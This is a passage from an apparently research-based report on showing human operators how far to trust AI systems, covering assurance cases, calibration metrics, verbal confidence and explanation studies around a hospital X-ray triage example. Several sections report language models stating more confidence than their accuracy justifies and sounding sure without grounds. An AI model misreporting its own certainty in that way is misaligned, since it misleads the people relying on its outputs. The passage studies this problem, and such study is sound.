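The researchers recruited a small convenience sample, but the gap between 20 and 10 among the same 21 people is too large to attribute to chance. People felt sure about what was on the screen but much less sure about what the scores left out.

Participants rated their own understanding, and no question tested it. Some of the ten who thought they knew what the score does not represent may have been mistaken. The others knew there was a gap in their understanding, which might make them more careful with the grades. The survey did not test this, because participants had no decision to make.

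The order of the layers may be part of the cause. "Details on demand" works for readers who look for the details, but few others will see a limit that appears only in the last layer. A system's main limits therefore belong in the overview, in type as large as the grade.

### A small assurance case

Neither the card nor the dashboard contains a reason to move from "90 of 100" to "safe enough here". An assurance case supplies one. For the X-ray tool, a small case might look like this:

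**Claim:** The tool is safe enough to order the reading queue in this hospital.

1. It moves most diseased images forward. *Evidence:* it flagged 90 of 100 in the test.
2. Flagged images do not pile up. *Evidence:* it flagged 180 of 1,000 images in the test, and staffing records show that radiologists could read that share within an hour.
3. A diseased image that it misses still gets read in time. *Evidence:* the hospital's logs show that radiologists read 99% of images within a day.

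**Assumption:** this hospital's images resemble the tested ones.

The numbered lines are sub-claims, and the main claim needs all three. The first two depend on the assumption, but the third hardly does. If the hospital buys portable machines, a reader can see that sub-claims 1 and 2 are no longer supported but sub-claim 3 still is. The worst likely outcome is then a poorly ordered queue, with every image still read within a day. The card's entry about portable machines gave the same fact but not this consequence.

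Writing out the argument also exposes faults in it. The logs behind sub-claim 3 come from before the hospital had the tool. Once flagged images go first, unflagged ones wait longer, including the missed cases, so the logs no longer support the sub-claim even though they are accurate. Safety engineers call this kind of reason to doubt a claim a defeater. The hospital could address this one by running the tool for a month and measuring the waits again.

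An auditor has time to follow all this, and a purchasing committee might too, but a radiologist on shift should get the conclusion and its main assumption.

### Stating confidence in the whole case

A committee that has read the case still has to decide how sure it is of the top claim. If it is 90% sure of each of the three sub-claims, and they are independent, it should be about 73% sure that all three are true. If they are not independent, the figure could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. Three sub-claims that each look solid can therefore leave a fair amount of doubt about the top claim, and a case for a real system may have dozens of sub-claims.

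Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) took up this problem in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, which covers assurance cases about the safety of the most capable general models. Their worked example is an argument that a model is not capable enough to add much to the danger of cyberattacks. They found it hard to put a number on confidence, although trying to do so can improve the case. To make the estimates easier to repeat, they used a version of the Delphi method with a panel made up entirely of language models. In this method, panel members give separate estimates, read each other's reasons and estimate again.

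One proposal for executives, who will not read the case, is a diagram with four parts: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, how far experts agree, and a number for overall confidence. The diagram shows differences that the number alone would hide. Suppose two cases both come out at 73%. In one, the evidence is strong, the reasoning is sound and the experts all give figures close to 73%, so the executive has to decide whether 73% is enough. In the other, the evidence is thin and the experts range from 50% to 95%, so the better decision is probably to pay for more tests.

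The agreement part could mislead if the opinions come from language models. Models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, and their agreement would then look like confirmation. A company should state on the diagram who the experts were.

The diagram is a proposal, and we don't yet know how executives would read it. The closest evidence comes from climate science, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also rates evidence and agreement and attaches phrases such as "very likely" to its findings. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found that ordinary readers took these phrases to mean less extreme probabilities than the panel intended, and that printing the numerical range beside the words reduced the gap. This is a reason to keep the number on the diagram, even though it is the hardest part to produce.

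### The Trust Calibration Maturity Model

Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) proposed a more compact summary, the *Trust Calibration Maturity Model*. An assessor scores how mature one system is for one task on each of five dimensions. The last column of the table applies these dimensions to the X-ray tool.

| Dimension | What it concerns | Evidence for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | How well anyone has measured its performance on the task | 1,000 images, none from this hospital |
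| Bias and robustness quantification | How results change between groups and conditions | Two age groups, no portable machines |
| Transparency | How much outsiders can learn about the system | A model card from the vendor |
| Safety and security | Protection against harm and misuse | Nothing supplied |
| Usability | Whether people can use it as intended | No tests with radiologists |

The scores are meant to go beside the performance figures. A high score for performance characterization means that somebody has measured the tool's performance thoroughly, but that performance may still be poor. Readers could easily mistake the score for a mark of quality, just as they read a seal with a narrow scope as a general verdict. The word "mature" makes this mistake more likely because it sounds like praise.

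Scoring one task at a time is sensible, because a system may have plenty of evidence for sorting images and none for writing reports. The five scores should also stay separate. If the hospital averaged them, a good usability score could hide that nobody had looked at security.

The model's most useful feature is the security row, for which the vendor supplied nothing. On an ordinary card, the vendor could have omitted security, and readers would have noticed only if they had thought to look for it.

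### Missing evidence

People are bad at noticing what a document leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed this in *Fault Trees*, using a diagram of reasons a car might not start. Participants who got a version without several of the main branches should have moved the probability of the missing causes to the branch marked "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics did little better. The study is old and concerned cars, but its finding may apply to assurance cases, which are also trees, and the survey of the EU dashboard suggests the same problem.

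The X-ray case above has this kind of gap. None of its sub-claims concerns what radiologists do with an unflagged image. If they start to skim those images, a patient the system missed may have their image read within a day and still go undiagnosed. All the evidence in the assurance case could still be correct, and the calculated confidence would not change, because the calculation covers only the stated sub-claims.

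Fixed lists help readers notice the gaps that the lists' makers foresaw, because an empty row is much easier to see than a missing paragraph. The 31 attributes worked this way, and so do the five dimensions and the Evaluation Cards for published test scores. But a list of headings can also make a document look complete, and a vendor can fill a row with a sentence that contains no evidence, such as "Performance is monitored regularly."

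A hospital can add a "Not tested" line above the results. Somebody other than the vendor should write it, preferably a person who knows the work. The radiographers who take the portable machines around the wards would have listed those images from the start.

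## Showing how sure the system is about one output

Cards, dashboards and assurance cases describe a system as a whole, but a radiologist has to decide about the image on the screen. A confidence score is the system's own estimate of how likely one output is to be correct. Unlike a seal, it differs from image to image, so it could help the radiologist by showing which flags to doubt, if it is accurate and the radiologist acts on it.

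### Checking whether the scores come true

Confidence scores are well calibrated if outputs marked 90% are right 90% of the time. Nobody can check this on a single output, because it is either right or wrong. The usual method is to group outputs with similar scores and compare each group's score with the share that turned out to be right.

Suppose the X-ray tool marked 200 outputs 90% and another 100 outputs 60%, and later checks found that 150 of the 200 and 60 of the 100 were right. The outputs marked 90% were right only 75% of the time, a gap of 0.15, while the others have no gap. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

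(200/300) × 0.15 + (100/300) × 0 = 0.10

In this example, the whole error comes from the outputs marked 90%, which a busy radiologist is least likely to check.

Scores can have a low calibration error without being useful. If the tool had marked all 300 outputs 70%, its error would be zero, because 210 of them were right, but the scores would not help the radiologist choose which ones to check. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two more measures. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores would give about 50%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each output's score and its result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and in the form used here, lower is better.

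| | Original scores (90% and 60%) | Corrected scores (75% and 60%) | 70% on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Discrimination (ties count half) | 58% | 58% | 50% |
| Brier score | 0.220 | 0.205 | 0.210 |

The original scores have a worse Brier score than a useless 70% on every output. A vendor can fix the calibration by lowering 90% to 75%, using only past results. This does not improve discrimination, because the same outputs still rank above the others.

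Newer AI models have improved more at calibration than at discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues gave two sets of tasks to 15 models released between 2024 and mid-2026 and asked them to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated on both sets. Discrimination generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on general research tasks, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

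Errors in the answer key can also make a system look overconfident, because confident, correct answers get marked wrong. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service set, and calibration looked much better once Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out. A hospital could misjudge the X-ray tool in the same way if it checked the tool's scores against one tired radiologist's readings.

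A system that is well calibrated in a test may also be poorly calibrated in a new place. If the X-ray tool put 50% on every flag, that score would be perfectly calibrated in the vendor's test, where half the flags were right. At the clinic with less disease, where about one flag in six is right, 50% would be about three times the share that are right.

### Better-matched trust without better decisions

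*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) was an early test of whether people use such scores. The researchers asked 72 crowd workers to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. Participants guessed alone, then chose between their own answer and a model's. Half also saw a sentence giving how many times out of ten the model was correct on similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores were well calibrated.

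Without scores, people chose the model's answer about equally often whether the model was nearly certain or close to guessing. Showing scores made them choose it much more often when the model's confidence was above 80%, but made little difference at lower levels. People may need to see both high and low scores before a score means much to them, which could explain why scores did not change what people did in Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating experiment.

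The better-matched trust did not make people's final decisions more accurate. When the model's confidence was high, people had usually reached the same answer already, so the score had little effect. When its confidence was low, the case was generally hard for people too, and their own answers were no better than the model's. A low score prompts people to use their own judgement, which helps only if that judgement is better than the model's on that case.

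A radiologist might gain more than these participants did. If the tool's confidence is low because a shadow is faint, the radiologist may be unsure too, but if it is low because the training data had few examples of a particular implant, the radiologist may have no trouble. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tried to give half the participants a similar advantage by telling them a fact the model lacked (marital status), but this did not improve the results. With only nine people in each version of the experiment, the study could easily have missed a modest gain.

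### Scores that are too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when the scores are wrong. In their first experiment, 126 people guessed which city a photograph showed, saw an AI's answer with a confidence score, and could then change their guess. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The 80% group saw the same average score and accuracy as in the X-ray example above.

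| Average score | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

When confidence scores were ten points too high or too low, people lost about 40% or more of the benefit. Only 26% of those who saw inflated scores and 29% of those who saw deflated ones identified the problem, fewer than the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers. Most thought the scores were about right. These participants got no feedback on whether the AI's answers were correct, but even with feedback, they would have needed about 140 checked cases to reliably tell a true accuracy of 70% from a claimed 80%.

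In the second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the scores were too high, too low or accurate, and showed them the correct answers during practice. Of those with inaccurate scores, 74% to 76% recognised the problem, which mostly shows that they had taken in what they were told. Knowing that the scores were inflated led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but also to trust the AI's predictions less (4.4 against 5.2 for the uninformed group) and reject more correct ones. Their overall results did not improve significantly.

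People seem to have concluded that the AI with inflated scores was worse, although its accuracy was the same. If an AI's scores are ten points too high, the sensible response is to subtract ten points. A vendor that finds its scores are inflated should therefore correct them, as in the middle column of the X-ray table, before it considers a warning.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles with a simulated AI that was right on half of them. Each of the AI's answers was labelled high, medium or low confidence. Seeing the answer raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label fitted it (high when right, low when wrong), but by only 2 points when the label was reversed.

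Low confidence labels on correct answers did the most harm. Fregosi and colleagues calculated a ratio that is above 1 when people who start with a wrong answer reject the AI's correct answer more often than they accept it. The ratio was 0.54 when the label fitted the answer and 6.29 when it did not. High confidence labels on wrong answers also misled people, though less often.

This experiment used "calibrated" in an unusual sense, judging each answer separately. In the usual sense, even perfectly calibrated scores will sometimes accompany confident mistakes, because one in ten outputs marked 90% should be wrong. Fregosi and colleagues measured how much harm a misleading label does on the puzzles where it appears.

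Inflated confidence scores may sometimes help. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an experiment in which presenting AI models as more confident than they were improved people's accuracy. This is plausible where people are too reluctant to take advice, like the dermatologists who accepted only about 10% of the AI's corrections. But inflated scores would harm anyone who already follows the AI too readily, and both groups usually see the same display. If users found out that the scores were inflated, their trust would probably fall too far, as it did in Li and colleagues' second experiment.

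### Probabilities compared with explanations

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares confidence scores with other kinds of help. In the study, 100 people each attempted ten visual puzzles that involved working out the missing panel of a pattern. Some had help from an AI, which was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. Of these people, some saw only the AI's answer, some also saw the probability it gave each option, and others also saw a heat map or an explanation written by a language model.

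Recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people rejected in favour of the right one, was 37.5% with probabilities and 16.2% with written explanations. With 20 people per group, the differences in recovery between the four kinds of help fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). People who saw probabilities also accepted fewer of the AI's right answers, 75.8% against 84.2%. The better recovery raised accuracy by about 8.5 points and the lower acceptance reduced it by about 5, leaving a net difference too small to distinguish from chance.

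Another weakness of the comparison is that the probabilities and the explanations came from different AI systems. The researchers chose puzzles on which the systems were right equally often, but one system's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

In a second study, on law-school admission questions, the order reversed. Recovery was 35.0% with probabilities and 47.5% with a language model's explanations. People who saw probabilities got 47.0% of these questions right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 60% for the AI alone.

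People in the puzzle study did not make full use of the AI's probabilities. Cohen and colleagues later calculated how a simple rule would have scored if it had made the final choice. The rule accepts the AI's answer when the AI's two highest probabilities are far apart, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. It would have scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities. The rule may do less well on new puzzles, but the result suggests using confidence scores to decide which cases go to a person, as well as showing them to that person.

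### Whole answers, reasoning steps or single words

A chatbot's answer can contain several claims, some much safer than others, so a single score may hide the weak one. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could click the links in an answer or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty, and the others saw it in one of three forms:

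- a bar with one figure for the whole answer
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own figure
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

The shading raised people's agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose by about six points when the AI was right and by at least five when it was wrong, so the shading did not help people decide when to agree. A word's probability is also an imperfect guide to whether a statement is true, because a model may split the probability between two words that mean the same thing.

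The diagram did not change agreement, but it made people check less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without the diagram, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without leaving the page, which would save time if the figures were good. They adjusted the diagram's figures to calibrate them but did not select answers with good figures, and they note that current methods often remain overconfident when an answer is wrong.

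None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. The participants were graduates without medical jobs, whereas a doctor might know which of the diagram's arguments to question. Still, the results show that people can rely on a detailed display instead of checking the sources, as well as be prompted by it to check them, so a test of such a display should count how often people look at the sources.

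### Confidence in words

Language models can also put their confidence in words, and many readers find "probably" more natural than 70%. But people interpret such words very differently. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), studies have found that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Readers also assign the same phrase a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe, so a patient may assign different probabilities to "possibly cancer" and "possibly a strain".

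Models and people also differ in what they mean by words for uncertainty, as *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports, and readings vary between fields and cultures. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that GPT-4o's wording depends on the language. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions of certainty were hedges, while in Mandarin 80% were strong. A hospital that tested a chatbot's wording in English would therefore know little about how patients read it in Mandarin.

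A fixed scale solves part of the problem. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models chose among ten phrases, each tied to a range, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Printing the range beside the phrase helped readers of the climate panel's reports, and a display could do the same. Everyone would then know what the model's statement meant, though the statement could still be wrong.

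The confidence that models state in words is often inaccurate. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models answered exam questions with ten options and got 16% to 29% right. Every main model stated more confidence than its accuracy justified. The calibration error of these statements was 0.29 to 0.58 higher than that of the models' internal probabilities, a difference several times the total error in the X-ray example. Those models did poorly on a hard test, but *MetaFaith* (Liu, Rudner and Cohan, 2025) found that a wide range of models largely fail to match their wording to their internal uncertainty.

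Training may be one reason a model's stated confidence is unreliable. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) traced models' expressions of confidence to the training text that influenced them, and distinguished text about the question from generic examples of sounding sure. They conclude that models may learn how to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

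A model's reported confidence also depends on how the developer asks for it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that prompts with the same meaning could shift a model's score for the same answer enough to change a decision. If a hospital sent every draft scoring below 80% to a pharmacist, rewording the prompt could change which drafts the pharmacist saw.

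One alternative is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found this the most informative single signal, with about twice the resolution of stated confidence at about ten times the cost. The analysis of self-reported confidence is less favourable to this method, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time, and finds that asking the model how sure it is competes well with costlier methods. Both studies agree that stated confidence alone should not settle whether to accept an answer, so it is better used as a reason to check one.

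### Measured reliability in place of the model's own statement

An organisation could also show how often the model has been right on that kind of task, instead of showing the model's stated confidence. For example, when a hospital's chatbot drafts a reply to a patient about medication, the screen might show "Pharmacists found 34 of the last 40 medication drafts correct." There is a strong case for doing this by task, because a model's "90%" may be reliable on one task but not on another. *BAS* (2026), a study of how well models' confidence supports decisions, found that the best models had almost no calibration error on multiple-choice medical questions but were severely overconfident in some harder settings.

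Choosing the kind of task is difficult. A broad category such as "all drafts" gives every output the same figure, so it has the same weakness as reporting 70% on everything. A narrow category contains few cases, so its figure is imprecise. For example, 34 right out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 71% to 93%. The hospital also has to keep checking drafts, which takes pharmacists' time.

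A record of the last 40 cases would also lag behind changes in the system's reliability. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues from the US Army's research laboratory, points out that an AI's reliability can change quickly with its surroundings while people's trust lags behind. Combining the record with the model's score seems better, because the score shows which outputs differ from the rest and the record shows how far to correct the score.

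### Counting verified claims

A system can also check the model's claims against outside sources and show how many have sources, instead of relying on the model's own confidence. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed 81 people three short academic summaries each, some true and some invented. One summary had no label, one had a "Made with AI" banner, and one had a panel showing, for example, that 5 of 5 claims had sources. People rated how factual each summary was from 0 to 10.

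| | Invented summary | True summary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Panel of verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

The panel had a large effect, but it was always correct because the researchers set it by hand, giving full marks to true summaries and none to invented ones. The experiment therefore does not show what people do when the panel is wrong, and the researchers call the result an upper bound. The topics were also not fully balanced, since every invented summary shown with a panel was about matcha tea.

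A real panel probably could not be this accurate. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested their automatic scoring method on 200 answers from a language model, 41 of which another model judged to be false. The method's discrimination was 54%, barely better than chance (50%). The part that counted supporting sources did no better than chance (47%), because popular misconceptions also have many sources. Checking whether the answering model contradicted itself over five attempts did somewhat better, at 60%.

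People who trusted the panel as much as these participants did would therefore often be misled. In Fregosi and colleagues' experiment, people accepted wrong answers more readily when a label expressed high confidence, and "5 of 5 claims verified" sounds stronger than "high confidence". Before using such a panel, a hospital would need to show people some false answers with every claim marked as verified and count how many they caught.

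### An uncertainty plot in a mental health clinic

Professionals can use a display of uncertainty without knowing the technical terms for it. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five clinical psychologists at a Danish online clinic while they used a model on invented patients. The model suggests which of four conditions to treat, such as depression or panic disorder. It runs 100 times on each patient, each time with a random 5% of its connections switched off, which gives 100 slightly different probabilities for each condition.

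The screen showed the probability estimates as violin plots, which are fattest where most of the 100 estimates fall. A shape far to the right means a high probability, and a wide shape means the estimates disagree. The researchers called the position "confidence" and the width "uncertainty". The psychologists kept mixing up the two words but read the shapes correctly. One looked for where "this big round shape" lay on the scale, and another described a spread-out shape as the model being "unsure".

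One psychologist said that the probability itself hardly mattered, but that the whole team should review the patient if the plotted shapes for two conditions overlapped too much. This is close to the rule that Cohen and colleagues calculated, which depended on the gap between the two highest probabilities. Several of the psychologists would let the model send clear cases straight to an interview, but one objected to letting it turn anyone away. The psychologists also wanted the system to alert them when it was too uncertain to be trusted.

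Five people is a small sample, although the clinic's screening team has only nine. The study did not measure whether the plots led to better decisions, and the psychologists saw no record of how often the model had been right. They also noticed that the model used questionnaire scores but did not use patients' written comments, which might reveal a risk of suicide. No plot could show this omission, and the model's estimates for such a patient could agree closely without reflecting that risk, the most urgent fact about the patient.

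## Explanations that reveal errors and explanations that reassure

A confidence score of 60% gives a radiologist a reason to look at an X-ray again, but it doesn't show what might be wrong. An explanation can show that, but it can also make a wrong flag look better supported than it is, so the test of an explanation is whether it makes a wrong output easier to spot.

### Four kinds of explanation

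Operators mostly meet four kinds. The last column gives one way each could expose a false flag.

| Kind | Example for the X-ray tool | What could give a false flag away |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted inputs | A red patch over the lower left lung | The patch lies on a metal clip |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier X-rays with confirmed disease that the tool rates as most alike | They look nothing like this one |
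| Written reasons | "Dense shadow behind the heart, typical of pneumonia" | There is no shadow there |
| Conversation | A chatbot that answers "Which part of the image mattered most?" | Its answer does not fit the image |

An explanation can expose an error only if it tends to look different when the tool is wrong. Suppose half of all flags are right, as in the vendor's test, and the red patch falls somewhere plausible on 95% of the right ones. If it also falls somewhere plausible on 90% of the wrong ones, a plausible patch raises the chance that a flag is right from 50% to 51%. If it falls somewhere plausible on only 30% of the wrong ones, a plausible patch raises the chance to 76% and an implausible one lowers it to 7%. A radiologist can't tell from one plausible patch which case applies, so somebody has to collect the tool's wrong flags and check how often their patches look plausible.

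### When checking is worth the effort

Many experiments had found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance, and some researchers concluded that people are simply prone to it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose between doing the task themselves, checking the AI's answer and just accepting it. Accepting takes no effort, so people check only when checking is much easier than doing the task, or when a right answer is worth the effort. An explanation that takes as long to follow as the task takes to do will therefore do little to reduce over-reliance. They suspect this happened in some earlier studies, where people had to read an AI's argument about a passage hardly longer than the argument.

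They tested the account on mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was usually a highlighted route to the exit it had chosen, and when the AI was wrong this route passed through a wall. The researchers counted how often people accepted wrong answers. Five experiments with 731 people found the following:

- Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. Adding the highlighted route made no detectable difference on either, but it reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50.
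- Written directions ("left, left, up") led to more over-reliance than the highlighted route and were no better than giving no explanation.
- When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version.
- People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent.
- Given the choice, people gave up more of their pay to get the explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and more for highlighted routes than for written ones.

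These results are good evidence that over-reliance depends on effort and reward, but weaker evidence about the explanations that real systems provide. A maze route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, but a red patch highlighted on a lung image does not. Vasconcelos and colleagues say that such highlights give incomplete information, and that they used perfect explanations, which real AI systems do not supply.

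The account also predicts that radiologists who weigh effort against reward would check the images the X-ray tool flags and skim the rest, although a missed disease is usually a worse error than a false alarm. Suppose a careful reading takes three minutes. Half the flags are false, so a radiologist who checks them finds an error about every six minutes. One in 82 unflagged images is a miss, so finding one takes about four hours. Explanations offer little help with finding these misses, because the tool has normally found nothing to highlight on an image it did not flag.

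### A dashboard and a chatbot for drone alerts

If the account is right, a chatbot should help people catch errors, because it makes explanations easier to get. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested one with a system that detects cyberattacks on drones, in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. Their 57 participants had some experience with AI, though not necessarily with drones. Each judged the same 20 alerts before and after seeing the system's help. The system was right on 14 and wrong on six.

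One group saw only the system's verdict. Another could open a dashboard of charts showing, for example, which signals had driven the verdict and what change would have reversed it. The third asked a chatbot questions, and it ran the same analyses and summarised them in words.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| RAIR (took the system's right answer over their own wrong one) | 35% | 50% | 48% |
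| RSR (kept their own right answer against its wrong one) | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved decisions, but people who had them scored little better than the 70% they would have got by copying the system every time. In this experiment the explanations mostly reassured people, who gave up most of their own correct answers when the system was wrong.

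The chatbot group kept the fewest of their own correct answers, and rated their explanations slightly more useful than the dashboard group did (4.10 against 3.90). Nguyen and colleagues think that fluent prose made the advice easier to accept. They may be right, and that fits the account above, since a chatbot makes reasons easier to get without making them easier to check against the drone's raw signals. But the gap between 29% and 11% could be chance, because each group had only 19 people, their scores varied widely, and the paper's tests compare all three groups at once.

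### Four styles for security analysts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation on a similar task. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students sorted simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false alarms, with an AI's recommendation beside each alert. Each participant saw four alerts in each style. The first style was a confidence bar, and the second was two or three sentences of reasons. The third gave the conditions that would have changed the verdict, with sliders to try them out. The fourth showed the confidence bar and revealed the reasons on request.

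| | Confidence bar | Written reasons | What would change it | Bar, reasons on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |

The sliders improved accuracy over the bar alone and over written reasons, but they took the most time and effort. Showing reasons on request took less effort and gave about the same accuracy as the sliders (the difference was within chance).

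Rajhans labels the last row "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system, so a high score means more trust, not trust that better matches the system's reliability. Rajhans gives no separate figures for the AI's wrong recommendations, so the 82% could come from people catching errors or from people accepting good advice more readily. In the drone experiment, much of the gain came with people giving up correct answers of their own. Rajhans writes that novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically, but does not count how often. Every participant received explanations, so the study cannot show that any style is better than none. Rajhans is a manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks and calls the resulting guidelines preliminary.

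### Ten clinicians, ten reactions

Group averages can hide people whom an explanation harms. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetrics trainee to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. The participants judged 65 images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and its explanation. The explanation showed parts of past images that the model rated as similar.

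The sonographers' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates, and to 14.3 with the explanations, though this second drop could easily be due to chance. The rounds always came in the same order, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The model's own average error was 9.4 days. All ten sonographers would probably have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates, but they had little basis for knowing this because they normally measure the head and do not judge age by eye.

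With explanations, six of the ten participants reduced their error, by up to 7.1 days, and four increased it, by up to 4.6 days. One of the four wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and stopped looking at its estimates. The explanations put this clinician off the model rather than reassuring them, which did harm because the model was better than the clinician. Another participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and that person's error fell by 7.1 days.

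Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, though a study of ten people could have detected only a very strong predictor. People who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.74). Earlier research on doctors found no such link between opinion and effect, so a hospital should not rely on these opinions without measuring whether performance improved.

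The explanations did not raise trust. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants did become slightly more confident in their own estimates. Cohen and colleagues compared probabilities with written explanations and got different results on different tasks. In one puzzle study, they also found that adding an explanation raised people's confidence without making them more accurate.

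### Explanations with nothing in them

If people like explanations regardless of what they contain, a vendor could please them with uninformative ones. For example, the X-ray tool might print "Flagged because the image has features associated with disease" under every flag. Researchers call such explanations placebic, after the placebo.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested explanations with online workers solving chess puzzles. The workers practised on up to ten puzzles, and when they made a wrong move, a computer recommended the right one. Some got no reason for the recommendation, some got an empty reason, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and some got a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then attempted up to five puzzles without help.

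People who had read useful reasons scored 0.129 on these puzzles, on a measure that rewards solving them quickly and in few moves. Those who had read empty reasons scored significantly lower, at 0.102. Those who had read no reasons scored 0.110, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. The researchers excluded 163 of the 371 attempts because people did not finish, took too long or made too many mistakes, so these scores describe the more persistent participants.

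Satisfaction did not differ between people who got useful reasons, empty reasons or no reasons, and people did not rate the useful reasons as more explanatory than the empty ones. A satisfaction survey would therefore have missed the one difference that mattered. The results also contradict the paper's opening claim that almost any explanation pleases people more than none. The reasons may not have raised satisfaction because each message blurred the rest of the screen and got in people's way.

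The experiment measured whether people learn from explanations. The recommended moves were always right, so it did not test how well empty reasons would hide a wrong recommendation. The cost-benefit account suggests they might hide it quite well, since they contain nothing to check.

### Watching a system work and changing its answer

People can also learn about a system by changing its output. *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction* (Liu, Marriott and colleagues, 2023) describes two experiments with optimisation software, which searches a huge number of possible solutions for a good one, for example when planning delivery routes. Users of such software can rarely tell how good its solution is. In one experiment, the software displayed the solutions it had found along the way and their quality, which could lead people to trust it too much. In the other, people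 could change the final solution themselves, and their trust matched the software's quality better.

A likely reason is that a series of improving solutions looks like evidence of a thorough search, although it does not show how far the last solution is from the best one. A planner can test the solution by altering it. The software has probably done well if every change makes the routes longer, but not if the planner finds a shorter route in two minutes.

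The equivalent for the X-ray tool would be a button that covers part of the image and runs the tool again. If the tool still flags the image with the supposedly diseased area covered, the disease was probably not the reason for the flag. An animation of the tool "scanning" the lungs would only reassure the radiologist. Using the button takes time, so it suits a difficult case or a safety review better than a full worklist.

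### Reading in what is not there

An explanation can be accurate and still mislead. When an AI tool flags a lung image, a red patch might mark the part of the image that most affected the flag. A radiologist could easily conclude that the tool considers the rest of the lung healthy, but the patch does not show that.

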